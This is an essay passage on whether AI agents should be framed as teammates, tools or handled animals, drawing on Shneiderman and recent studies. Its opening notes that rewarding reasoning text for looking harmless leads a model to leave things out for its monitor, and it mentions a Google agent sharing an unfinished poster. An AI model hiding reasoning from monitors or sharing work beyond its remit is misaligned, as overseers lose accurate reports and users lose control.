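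This method rewards text that helps a monitor predict what the model does, whereas rewarding text for looking harmless encourages the model to leave things out. The formula for legible robot motion similarly rewards movement that helps an observer correctly infer the robot's true goal. But the monitor in training is another program, and reasoning that helps it may not help a buyer who has two minutes to read it.

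### Is an agent a teammate?

Much of the theory of mutual predictability comes from human teams, so it matters how closely an AI agent resembles a human teammate. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI*, argues that comparing robots to teammates misleads designers. One team had a rescue robot describe its video images in text messages, although a photograph would have given its operators more detail sooner. Shneiderman prefers to call such machines, including the da Vinci surgical robot, "tele-bots", which people control and remain responsible for.

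Shneiderman also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling robots teammates encourages people to expect human behaviour and to react badly when they don't get it. The Google agent disappointed people in this way several times. For example, it shared the unfinished poster, which a human colleague would probably have known not to do.

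Defenders of the idea reply that a teammate needn't be human. In the discussion McCarthy started, Nancy Cooke quoted a paper she had co-written, which suggests thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. On this view, a machine can have its own role in shared work without being humanlike or in charge. Christopher Miller added that people often treat machines as teammates anyway, so researchers should study what happens when they do. Michael Rayo thought the word "tool" was dangerous too, because it hides how a machine's output changes people's thinking. He preferred to design for the joint activity of people and machines.

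Calling AI a teammate can affect how people respond to it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) combined a survey of 751 employees who used AI with two experiments based on written scenarios. Employees who already saw AI as a teammate tended to accept it more. But presenting it as a teammate lowered some measures of acceptance once the researchers accounted for how much of a mind people thought it had. Neither result shows whether the label helps people predict what the AI will do.

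Calling an AI agent a "teammate" or a "tool" can mislead people about what it will do. "Teammate" suggests that the agent shares a colleague's unwritten rules, and "tool" suggests that it will do only what someone tells it to. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that people act as handlers of AI systems, with a duty to use judgement and care because the systems can act independently. This comparison seems more accurate, since a dog handler expects a capable animal to misread some situations and keeps it on a lead. But an agent's habits may change with the next update, so its handler may not get the years that a dog handler can spend learning one animal's habits.
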